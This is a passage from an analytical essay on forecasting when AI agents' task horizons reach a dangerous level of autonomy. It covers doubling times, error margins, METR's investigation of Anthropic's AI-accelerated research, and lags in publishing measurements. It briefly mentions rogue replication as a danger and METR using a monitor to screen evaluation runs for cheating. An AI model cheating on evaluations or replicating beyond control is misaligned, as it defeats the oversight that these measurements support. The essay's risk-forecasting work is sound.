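The 50% horizon on real work doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam looks mainly at 80% success, so he sees near-stagnation where someone looking at 50% success would see rapid growth. These estimates are rough because they rely on a curve through two points and because the 80% values lie far below the shortest tasks in these bands. The October value matches Naam's 16 minutes, but he first adjusted OpenAI's data for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks, so the match is partly luck.

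His reading is the relevant one for outcomes that need reliability, such as research without people. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as 50% horizons, because its 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. OpenAI's data don't fit that expectation. But 80% horizons have stalled before and then jumped. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, no longer than those of older models, yet a few months later Mythos Preview reached about four hours by Naam's account. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Seven months of nearly flat results at one company are therefore weak evidence that the 80% horizon will stay flat.

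The larger practical problem is that OpenAI's hours and METR's are different units. On OpenAI's scale, an agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes is 6.2 doublings short of a work-month. If each doubling takes five months, the horizon reaches a work-month in May 2029, two years later than on METR's scale. Both dates can be right, because insiders and newcomers take different amounts of time to do the same task.

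The danger horizon and the current horizon therefore have to use the same kind of hours. The three-month research project from earlier takes an experienced insider 500 hours, and on OpenAI's scale, agents reach a 50% horizon of that length in early 2030. Someone who took the 500 hours from a laboratory's records and the current 40 hours from METR's chart would get October 2027 instead.

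## How much a wrong danger horizon moves the date

Even when measured in the right kind of hours, a danger horizon of 500 hours is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be 50 or 5,000. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, agents will reach 50 hours in October 2026, 500 in October 2027 and 5,000 in October 2028. A hundredfold difference in the danger horizon therefore moves the date by only two years.

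The formula for the crossing date shows why. If the true danger horizon is k times the estimate H, the wait becomes

D × log₂(kH / h) = D × log₂(H / h) + D × log₂ k

The first term on the right is the original wait, so the error adds D × log₂ k. That amount doesn't depend on H or h, so a tenfold error moves the date by the same number of months whether the danger horizon is a day or a year.

| Error in the danger horizon | Doublings | Shift at 3.6 months per doubling | Shift at 7 months per doubling |
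|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 4-fold | 2 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 24 months | 47 months |
| 250-fold (a work-day instead of a work-year) | 8.0 | 29 months | 56 months |

At the faster pace, the trend would reach Kokotajlo's one-year horizon for an automated coder 13 months after METR's one-month horizon, even though the two seem to reflect very different views of the danger.

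An error in the current horizon moves the date as far as an error of the same factor in the danger horizon, but in the opposite direction. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa puts the usual error bars at a factor of about two each way, which is 3.6 months either side of the date. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which corresponds to a 13-month range of dates. METR (2026) reports that fixing a modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which delays a crossing by up to only about five weeks. An error that inflates both horizons by the same factor cancels out, because the formula uses only their ratio.

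The same thing happens in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post that compares AI with human performance instead of using a fixed success rate. Its author says the horizons depend heavily on which human results are used. But using a stronger set of human results moved the estimated date at which AI matches people only from early to late 2026.

### Errors in the pace

The forecast wait is n × D, where n is the number of doublings left and D is the doubling time. If the estimate of D is 20% too short, the forecast wait is also 20% too short, so the most distant dates move the most.

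The two paces in the table differ by 3.4 months per doubling, so after three and a half doublings the dates they give are 12 months apart. A tenfold error in the danger horizon moves the date by the same amount at the faster pace. Three and a half doublings from Astra's 40 hours is about 460 hours. Finding out which pace is right is more useful than settling a tenfold disagreement about the danger horizon if that horizon is longer than 460 hours, and less useful if it is shorter.

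Kwa thinks the slope of the trend matters more than the exact horizon of any one model. He gave 2030 as the year the long-run trend reaches a horizon of one work-month, but at the recent pace that would happen in April 2027. At the recent pace, the danger horizon would have to be wrong by a factor of about 1,000 to move the date by three years.

Some errors in measured horizons also change the estimated doubling time. The original METR tasks ranged in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13 doublings. If METR's human times were accurate for the shortest tasks but rose gradually to twice the true value for the longest, the doubling time would change by only about 8%, so Kwa argues that such errors matter little. But a twofold error in the newest tasks changes the recent doubling time by nearly a fifth, because only six doublings separate o1 from Astra.

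Published error bands on crossing dates usually cover only part of the uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents change the software business, extends METR's trend to task lengths of a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear. It repeats the fit on 10,000 resampled sets of models and reports the middle 90% of the resulting dates. According to the study, these bands reflect the choice of models but not the uncertainty in METR's tasks. They also leave out uncertainty about which of the four lengths would mark dangerous autonomy.

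### How much error the warning can absorb

The choice of danger horizon hardly matters for some decisions. A country deciding whether to train more AI security specialists over the next ten years would reach the same answer with a danger horizon of a work-week or a work-year, because agents pass both by about the end of 2029 even if their task horizons double only every seven months.

Warning is another matter, because the time left may be no longer than the shift. If H is too high by a factor k, the warning disappears once D × log₂ k is as large as D × log₂(H / h). The doubling time drops out, and the condition is simply

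k ≥ H / h

A danger horizon of 167 hours is 4.2 times the current horizon of 40 hours. If the 167-hour estimate is too high by that factor, agents have already reached the true danger horizon, and no warning is left at any doubling time. If the estimate is ten times too high, the true danger horizon is about 17 hours, which agents passed around April 2026.

The tolerance for error shrinks as agents improve. In early 2025, when horizons were about an hour, the ratio was 167. A tenfold overestimate would still have left four doublings, or more than two years at the pace people expected then. The argument that precision matters little was therefore much more reassuring in 2025 than it is now.

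Underestimating the danger horizon leads people to take precautions early and bear the burden for longer, while overestimating it leads them to take precautions too late. Suppose someone's best estimate is a work-month, but they think it could easily be wrong by a factor of four either way. Their range of dates runs from September 2026 to late 2027. April 2027, in the middle of that range, would be a poor deadline for safeguards because there is a substantial chance that the crossing comes earlier.

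### The gap between benchmarks and research work

All of this assumes that horizons keep growing exponentially, and METR's data can't show that they will. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that four growth curves fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts.

It also assumes that ability on real work keeps pace with ability on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, accepts the logarithmic argument that even a 100-fold discrepancy is only seven doublings, but he disputes that the discrepancy stays the same size.

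He begins with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five points on this index has accompanied each doubling of the 80% horizon, which lets him estimate horizons for newer models. His gaps between benchmark and real-work horizons imply a benchmark horizon of almost nine hours, compared with OpenAI's 16 minutes on real work, and about six hours, compared with Google's nine minutes.

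A constant gap moves the date in the same way as an error in the danger horizon. OpenAI's factor of 33 produces the 18-month delay worked out earlier, and Google's factor of 41 adds a month. But the delay depends on whose hours are used to state the danger horizon. Naam mentions that METR's hours were thought to be up to ten times longer than an expert's. If they were ten times longer, a factor of 10 within the 33 reflects that difference. That factor doesn't apply to a danger horizon already stated in METR's hours, so the delay would be about six months instead of 18.

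The gap is even smaller at 50% success, where Astra's 40 hours is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes that OpenAI's October rates imply. That is just within the 5- to 18-fold difference in task times between METR's maintainers and contractors, so different human baselines could explain the whole gap at 50%, though probably not at 80%.

A widening gap is much more serious, because it changes the pace. If the gap itself doubles every G months, the horizon on real work grows at the rate

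1 / D(real) = 1 / D(benchmark) − 1 / G

When G equals the benchmark doubling time, real ability doesn't improve, however fast the benchmark horizon grows. The 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents on real work grew about 1.3-fold in the seven months to October, while a benchmark horizon doubling every 3.6 months would have grown almost fourfold. On those figures, the gap between the two roughly tripled.

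If the gap stays constant, agents reach a danger horizon of one work-month (in OpenAI's hours) at 80% success in mid-2029. If their 80% horizon instead keeps growing at the pace of those seven months, doubling every 19 months, they reach it in 2041.

The later date, however, would move ten years earlier if one success rate were three percentage points lower. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. If that figure had been 32%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 28 minutes instead of 16, a doubling time of about six months, and a crossing in early 2031. The date is this sensitive because 80% is so far from any success rate observed in these bands. Naam's own analysis uses more of OpenAI's data and adjusts for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and he reports that other adjustments don't change his conclusions much.

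OpenAI's data have other weaknesses as a test of a trend. According to its September 2026 report, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Harder assignments could hide progress, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. Naam notes that Google's chart covers only one period. It can therefore support his claim that the gap is large, but not that it is widening.

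The same September report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with Naam's 16 minutes because the intern works under human direction, while his figure refers to agents that succeed four times out of five on their own. For research that people still direct, the 16-minute figure therefore makes the danger look further away than it is.

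METR's investigation of Anthropic found that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, which is evidence against Naam's view. thezvi takes this as a sign that time is running out. But Naam could still be right, because METR warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). If so, the index could accelerate while agents improve much more slowly at the rest of research, and longer benchmarks alone wouldn't close that widening gap.

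It is still unclear whether the gap is widening. It would take perhaps another year of the same data, from more than one company, to tell whether the 80% horizon has stalled or the measurements are just noisy.

The benchmark data are also weak on reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected in May 2026 that a 50% success rate doesn't measure dependability, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. Moss argues that even METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. An error of that size would move the date when the trend crosses a danger horizon by 12 months if it were the same for every model, and by an unknown amount otherwise.

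### Whether hours are an even scale

The rule that each tenfold error moves the date by the same number of months also requires each doubling of human time to add the same difficulty for AI. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian used one difficulty curve for all 26 AI systems and tested its predictions on held-out groups of tasks. Both of their models beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy.

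The flat stretch they found, between 2 and 30 minutes, is far below the horizons of today's agents. Accounting for it changes the estimated horizons of AI systems from the GPT-4 era, in some cases beyond METR's error bars, but for the strongest systems their curves nearly coincide with the straight line. Current estimates therefore don't need much correction for the flat stretch.

The concern is what happens on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason in advance for tasks beyond about 30 hours to follow the same line, and that difficulty could flatten or steepen there. If each doubling of human time is s times as hard as the doublings so far, an error of factor k shifts the date by

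s × D × log₂ k

At 3.6 months per doubling, a tenfold error in the danger horizon moves the date by 12 months if s is 1, six if it is a half and 24 if it is 2. On a nearly flat stretch, the same error would barely move the date. That would be a problem, because agents would pass a work-week, a work-month and everything in between at almost the same time, and a rule with a trigger at each level would give hardly any more notice than a rule with a single trigger.

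Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI system without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track growing ability well even though its hours are somewhat unreliable. Ability could keep rising in a straight line for years while the hours became less and less accurate. A danger horizon is a number of hours, so anyone who uses one needs to know what ability score corresponds to, for example, a 500-hour project, and none of the 228 tasks is nearly long enough to establish that.

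### Work that doesn't fit one scale

A horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and treats the resulting horizons as summaries of that benchmark, which depend on the people, problems and attempts included. The 40- to 100-fold shortfall that METR found on visual computer use is an extreme case. If a dangerous project required as much skill at visual computer use as at coding, and the shortfall stayed constant, AI would cross the danger horizon 19 to 24 months later than the software trend implies.

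TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* reports OpenAI's estimates that, from August to October 2026, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. These differences would matter less if agents improved at the same rate on every kind of work, because each kind would then be a fixed number of months behind the best one. OpenAI's overall success rates can't show whether the rates of improvement are the same.

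For some work, task length may be the wrong measure of difficulty. Kwa mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. Pay should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why there was no correlation. Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar result by Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where that holds, an agent may complete a 500-hour project long before its horizon reaches 500 hours, or still fail at it long afterwards, so we can't use any doubling time to convert the danger horizon into a date.

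## What happens to the dates if the trend bends

The crossing dates for a work-month and a work-year assume that the doubling time stays constant until agents reach those horizons. But the trend has already bent once, from a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 to one about every 3.6 months in METR's latest figures, although errors in METR's estimates of how long people take to do long tasks could explain part of the change. Horizons grow because developers buy more computing power, hire more researchers, find better methods and, increasingly, use AI in their own research. A straight line on METR's chart shows only that the combined effect of these inputs has been steady. If one of them speeds up or runs out, the line can bend with no sign of it in the earlier points.

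### Horizons without a limit

If developers ever build an AI that can complete tasks of any length more often than not, horizons must at some point start to grow superexponentially, meaning that the doubling time itself shrinks. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. Such an AI would have no such length, so its horizon would be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. Thomas Kwa, in his note for METR, considers this a good argument.

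If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, as in Ord's model, steady cuts to that rate could make its horizon grow faster and faster. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has about a 1.7% chance of making a mistake that makes it fail the task in each hour of human work. Suppose developers cut that rate by 0.1 percentage points every month. The horizon would reach a work-month after 13 months and become infinite only about four months later, when the rate reaches zero.

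However, the argument doesn't establish when the trend will bend, and METR's early data showed no sign of a bend. An AI also doesn't need an infinite horizon to match people, because people fail at long projects too, and an AI that failed at them equally often would have a finite horizon.

To see what a bend does to the dates, suppose that the next doubling takes a time D and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take

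D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take only 10D in total. If the first doubling takes D = 3.6 months, a horizon that starts at GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September 2026 becomes infinite 36 months later, in September 2029. The table compares this with other rates of change, all with the same first doubling time.

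| Each doubling takes | Months to a work-month | Months to a work-year | Months to 100 work-years | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 6.6 | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| 10% less | 7.0 | 16 | 26 | 36 |
| The same time | 7.4 | 20 | 44 | Never |
| 10% more | 7.8 | 26 | 80 | Never |

Superexponential growth hardly changes the date of the work-month horizon, which is only two doublings away, but it moves the date of the 100-work-year horizon by more than five years. Its effect therefore depends mostly on how far away the danger horizon is.

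### The AI Futures model and METR's simpler one

When Kwa wrote about the AI Futures Project's forecasts in January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need was still three years, almost 14 doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.5's. Kwa reports that changing one parameter of the group's model, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", could move the forecast date of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, as in the table, but the model measures difficulty in effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) instead of calendar time. Kwa adds that there is little data for estimating the parameter.

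The forecasters came to see this as a serious weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, and that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

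The three authors weigh this method against the horizon trend and a third method based on revenue. Even so, their August forecasts for the automated coder were far apart:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

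These dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. The three ranges start within five months of each other, but their end dates span 40 years.

The group's dates have also moved a lot in a short time. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* covered a revision in December 2025 that delayed the group's milestones by about three years and put superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he and Lifland had shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. By August his median was November 2027. Moving a forecast two years in eight months may be a sensible response to new evidence, but the next revision could easily be just as large.

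METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes METR's simplified version of the AI Futures model, which estimates the time until AI does nearly all AI research and development. The simpler model makes it easier to see which assumptions produce the date, but it still depends on an assumption about how the pace will change as AI takes over more of the research.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

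METR examined that change of pace in its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. It had expected no dramatic change. METR reasoned that a clear acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power, so other inputs would probably have to increase a great deal to produce it.

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their combined effort equalled about two and a half people working full time, and METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, and surveys of how much AI was helping each team. Anthropic denied a few requests.

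METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave speed-ups from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold.

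METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. AI's autonomous work had so far been less important than its help to researchers, but METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

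If AI is already speeding up the research that produces better AI, the pace could keep rising. METR examined whether shortages of algorithmic ideas, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent this over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but it had little confidence in this finding because its understanding had changed several times as it got more information.

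Outsiders can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions, which also covered the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi. METR could still publish its general conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. I give those conclusions considerable weight, since METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate and had expected less acceleration. But METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the matter.

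### How fast the whole frontier is speeding up

Anthropic's estimates were lower. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model, put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, thezvi reports. The card for the later Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Both of Anthropic's numbers fall within METR's interval, so they are consistent with its estimate. The figures of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 don't establish that the acceleration is increasing, because the first is a minimum and all three largely use the same models.

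Including models from all developers lowered METR's estimate by more, to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Naam attributes much of the acceleration on the public record to Anthropic catching up with the leaders, which a company can do by improving quickly without advancing the frontier. METR also lists reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

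The best time horizon measured by METR doubled about every 4.5 months between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Between GPT-5 and Astra it doubled about every 3.1 months, which is 1.4 times as fast. If the dividing point is Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 instead, the ratio is only 1.2. These comparisons use three noisy readings from different sets of tasks, but they suggest that the frontier has sped up less than Anthropic has.

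The recent trend already includes at least part of the acceleration METR measured, which took place over the same months in which horizons grew to 40 hours. Halving the 3.6-month doubling time because of METR's finding would count that part twice. Only further acceleration would bring the dates forward.

### What caused the acceleration

Whether acceleration will continue depends partly on how much of the acceleration so far came from AI and how much from money. Spending has to grow ever faster to sustain acceleration, whereas better AI might sustain it by itself. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration so far, but their analysis doesn't determine AI's share.

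Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a more specific objection. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

AI would have to multiply effective research labour by 3.5 to double progress through labour alone. If compute for experiments grows in step with labour, each only has to double. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because the compute used to test ideas is separate from the compute used to train the final model.

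The split is somewhat artificial, since Anthropic might have had little use for the extra compute without AI to design and run the experiments. But it matters if chips become scarce. In this model, doubling research labour while compute stays fixed makes progress only 1.46 times as fast. Tadepalli takes his result as a reason to regulate R&D compute, which governments could probably measure more easily than how much AI helps a researcher.

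The economist Robin Hanson's *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, lists further possible explanations, including a one-time jump and companies optimising for the metrics. The public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos Preview, as thezvi acknowledges, but the unreleased models continued the faster growth afterwards. Their results don't rule out that Anthropic was optimising for its index.

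### AI Futures' November forecast

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published its newest dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI is now progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. That is close to what METR's figures imply, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

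All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo previously gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The authors also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

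They got July or September 2027 by extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgement. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The earliest date, a median of February 2027, came from rerunning the old model and keeping only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026.

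That last method deserves the least weight. It keeps only the model's fast runs, which assumes that the model is right and the world is following one of its fastest paths. But when something happens that a model gave a very low probability, the model may be wrong. The post looks for errors in the model and reaches no firm conclusion. Its other methods agree better, but several depend on data from Anthropic, so they could share the same error. The post also warns that it was written quickly and may contain mistakes.

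The forecast also puts AI-driven acceleration now at five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, but task horizons at about 11 months behind it. Either AI helps research more at a given horizon than the scenario assumed, or one of the two measurements is off. If AI helps more, any danger horizon for research acceleration taken from the scenario is too long.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

Computing power is the most obvious constraint. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expected growth in training compute and human research staff to slow, which would slow progress unless automation made up for it. Suppose growth in compute accounts for half of the growth in horizons, and then slows by half. Horizons would grow at three-quarters of their previous pace, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 to 4.8 months, and agents would reach a work-month horizon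 two and a half months later.

The post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown because reinforcement learning may have provided only a temporary boost. Suppose a company's total compute triples every year while the compute it spends on reinforcement learning grows tenfold, starting from 5% of the total. That share rises to 17% after one year and 56% after two. It would pass 100% in the third year, so reinforcement learning compute must start growing more slowly, closer to the rate of the total. The post still gives a median of three years until AGI, so expecting a slowdown is compatible with expecting early dates.

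Progress could also slow if developers run out of skills they can train by checking answers. METR is unsure how far the acceleration it found at Anthropic extends to vaguer tasks. Such a slowdown would postpone some dangers much more than others, because the choice of a research direction is hard to check, while it is usually clear right away whether an agent has broken into a computer system.

Finally, people may deliberately slow development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A pause delays the crossing by its full length only if every leading developer stops improving its models. Pausing releases alone doesn't delay it. If a company with a two-month lead pauses development for six months and its rivals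 carry on, progress at the frontier is delayed by only about two months.

### Three paths to a work-month

The table shows the crossing dates recalculated from Astra's 40 hours under three sets of assumptions. The faster path starts at about METR's shortest fitted doubling time and then speeds up sharply. The slower path returns to the old seven-month doubling time and adds a six-month pause by all leading developers.

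| Path | Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 3 months at first, each doubling 20% shorter | February 2027 | July 2027 |
| Steady | 3.6 months throughout | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| Slower | 7 months throughout, plus a 6-month pause | May 2028 | June 2030 |

On the faster path, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2027. That fits the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, although the horizons measured so far can be explained without such a steep bend.

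The faster path brings the work-month crossing forward by only two months, while the slower one delays it by 13. The steady forecast puts that crossing two doublings, or seven months, away, so acceleration has little time to change the date, and even an instant jump could bring it forward by no more than seven months. Someone who considers a work-month dangerous therefore doesn't need to believe in superexponential growth to be worried, and would learn more from signs of a slowdown than from further evidence of acceleration. If the danger horizon is a work-year instead, the faster path cuts ten months from a 20-month wait, so evidence about acceleration becomes much more valuable.

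## How old a horizon estimate is when it is published

METR published its estimate of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra's horizon on 20 November 2026, 78 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. On the steady path, agents need about 226 days to get from 40 hours to a work-month, so about a third of that time had passed before the estimate was public. OpenAI had also launched Astra's successor as its new flagship three days before METR's update, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

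The measurement lag has four parts. A developer uses a model internally before release, an evaluator gets access to it, the evaluator runs and checks the tests, and then the evaluator publishes a result. Meanwhile the best agents keep improving. If the frontier horizon doubles every D months, then over a lag of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L / D)

At 3.6 months per doubling, the frontier horizon grows 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. If a published frontier horizon of 40 hours is six months old, the best agents probably now have a horizon of about 127 hours.

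### From release to publication

METR needs at least one to two weeks to set up, run and review its tests of a model. Six attempts at each task come to about 1,000 runs, which METR says could in theory finish in a day, but it has to restart some runs when the software breaks or a task needs repair. Before the main runs, staff set up access to the model and try it on a small separate set of tasks to find a scaffold that suits it. If the model has open weights, they also need a hosting company that won't store the data, because some of the tasks are private. Afterwards, they look for cheating. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to screen 385 runs. Several people then review the runs that such a screen flags.

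The table compares the dates in METR's update log with the models' release dates, and adds Astra. The last column assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Model | Released | Horizon published | Days | Growth of the frontier meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 | 1.1-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 | 1.2-fold |
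| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 | 1.3-fold |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 | 1.4-fold |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 | 1.6-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 78 | 1.6-fold |

Only Opus 4.6 came close to the one-to-two-week minimum. Something other than a normal round of testing must have caused most of the delay for the slowest three models. The work of replacing the test suite is one likely cause. METR introduced its enlarged suite on 29 January 2026 and added Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 within a week, and Astra's estimate came with the next new suite. Switching suites also means re-estimating old models. METR (2026) did this in January for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, leaving out those that were no longer available, would have needed major changes to their scaffold, or had been far from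 the frontier.

Early access can remove this part of the lag. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and published the horizon on the day OpenAI released the model. In return for confidential information, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish the report. This gives the developer some control over the report's date as well as its content.

Some models never get a horizon estimate, or don't have one when it would be useful. In May 2026, METR's results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without one. GPT-5.5 was a capable model, one of only two out of six to make real progress on the NanoGPT speedrun. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and says it prioritizes evaluations used to assess risks from autonomy. It has a staff of about 30, according to The Indian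 Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, while several much larger companies release new models every few weeks.

### The months before release

METR publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public, so faster testing can't recover the time the developer has already spent using it. This gap is a problem for a warning system because, as METR points out, both of its precursors, AI R&D acceleration and rogue replication, can arise before a model's release.

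In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed for this by assuming that OpenAI might have had equally capable models 60 days before the release. (In some copies of the report a footnote number runs into the figure and turns it into 604. That can't be right, because even at the old seven-month pace a head start of 604 days would have put METR's worst case for April 2026 at about 30 hours, more than twice what it projected.)

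Adding 60 days to the lags in the table brings the total to 75 days for Opus 4.6 and 138 days for Astra. The frontier grows 1.6-fold in 75 days and 2.4-fold in 138 days.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that 60 days can be too short. The Indian Express reports that METR's investigation covered three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. Rodriguez describes all three as better than any model the public had seen. When METR's report came out on 5 November, Model 2 had gone unreleased for 97 to 127 days. Its age could exaggerate how far the public frontier trails the internal one, since a company may shelve a finished model because a better one is on its way. But that better model would also be internal, and Model 4 had finished training by 5 November.

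Internal use also makes the crossing date earlier. The April 2027 date for a work-month counts from Astra's release. If OpenAI had an equally capable agent 60 days earlier, the 40-hour horizon dates from early July, and the trend reaches a work-month inside a company in mid-February. Someone who read the 40-hour figure the day it came out would then have just under three months of warning, or just under five if they care only about released models. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, they would have about ten months before a company reached a work-month internally, so the lag takes away a larger share of the possible warning when progress is fast.

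A lag of four and a half months would also undermine a rule with graded triggers. Steps at 20, 40, 80 and 160 hours are 3.6 months apart at the current pace, so a regulator who relied on published readings would be more than one step behind the best model in existence. A developer that tests its own models could get readings sooner, but outsiders would have to trust its results.

### When the tests run out of hard tasks

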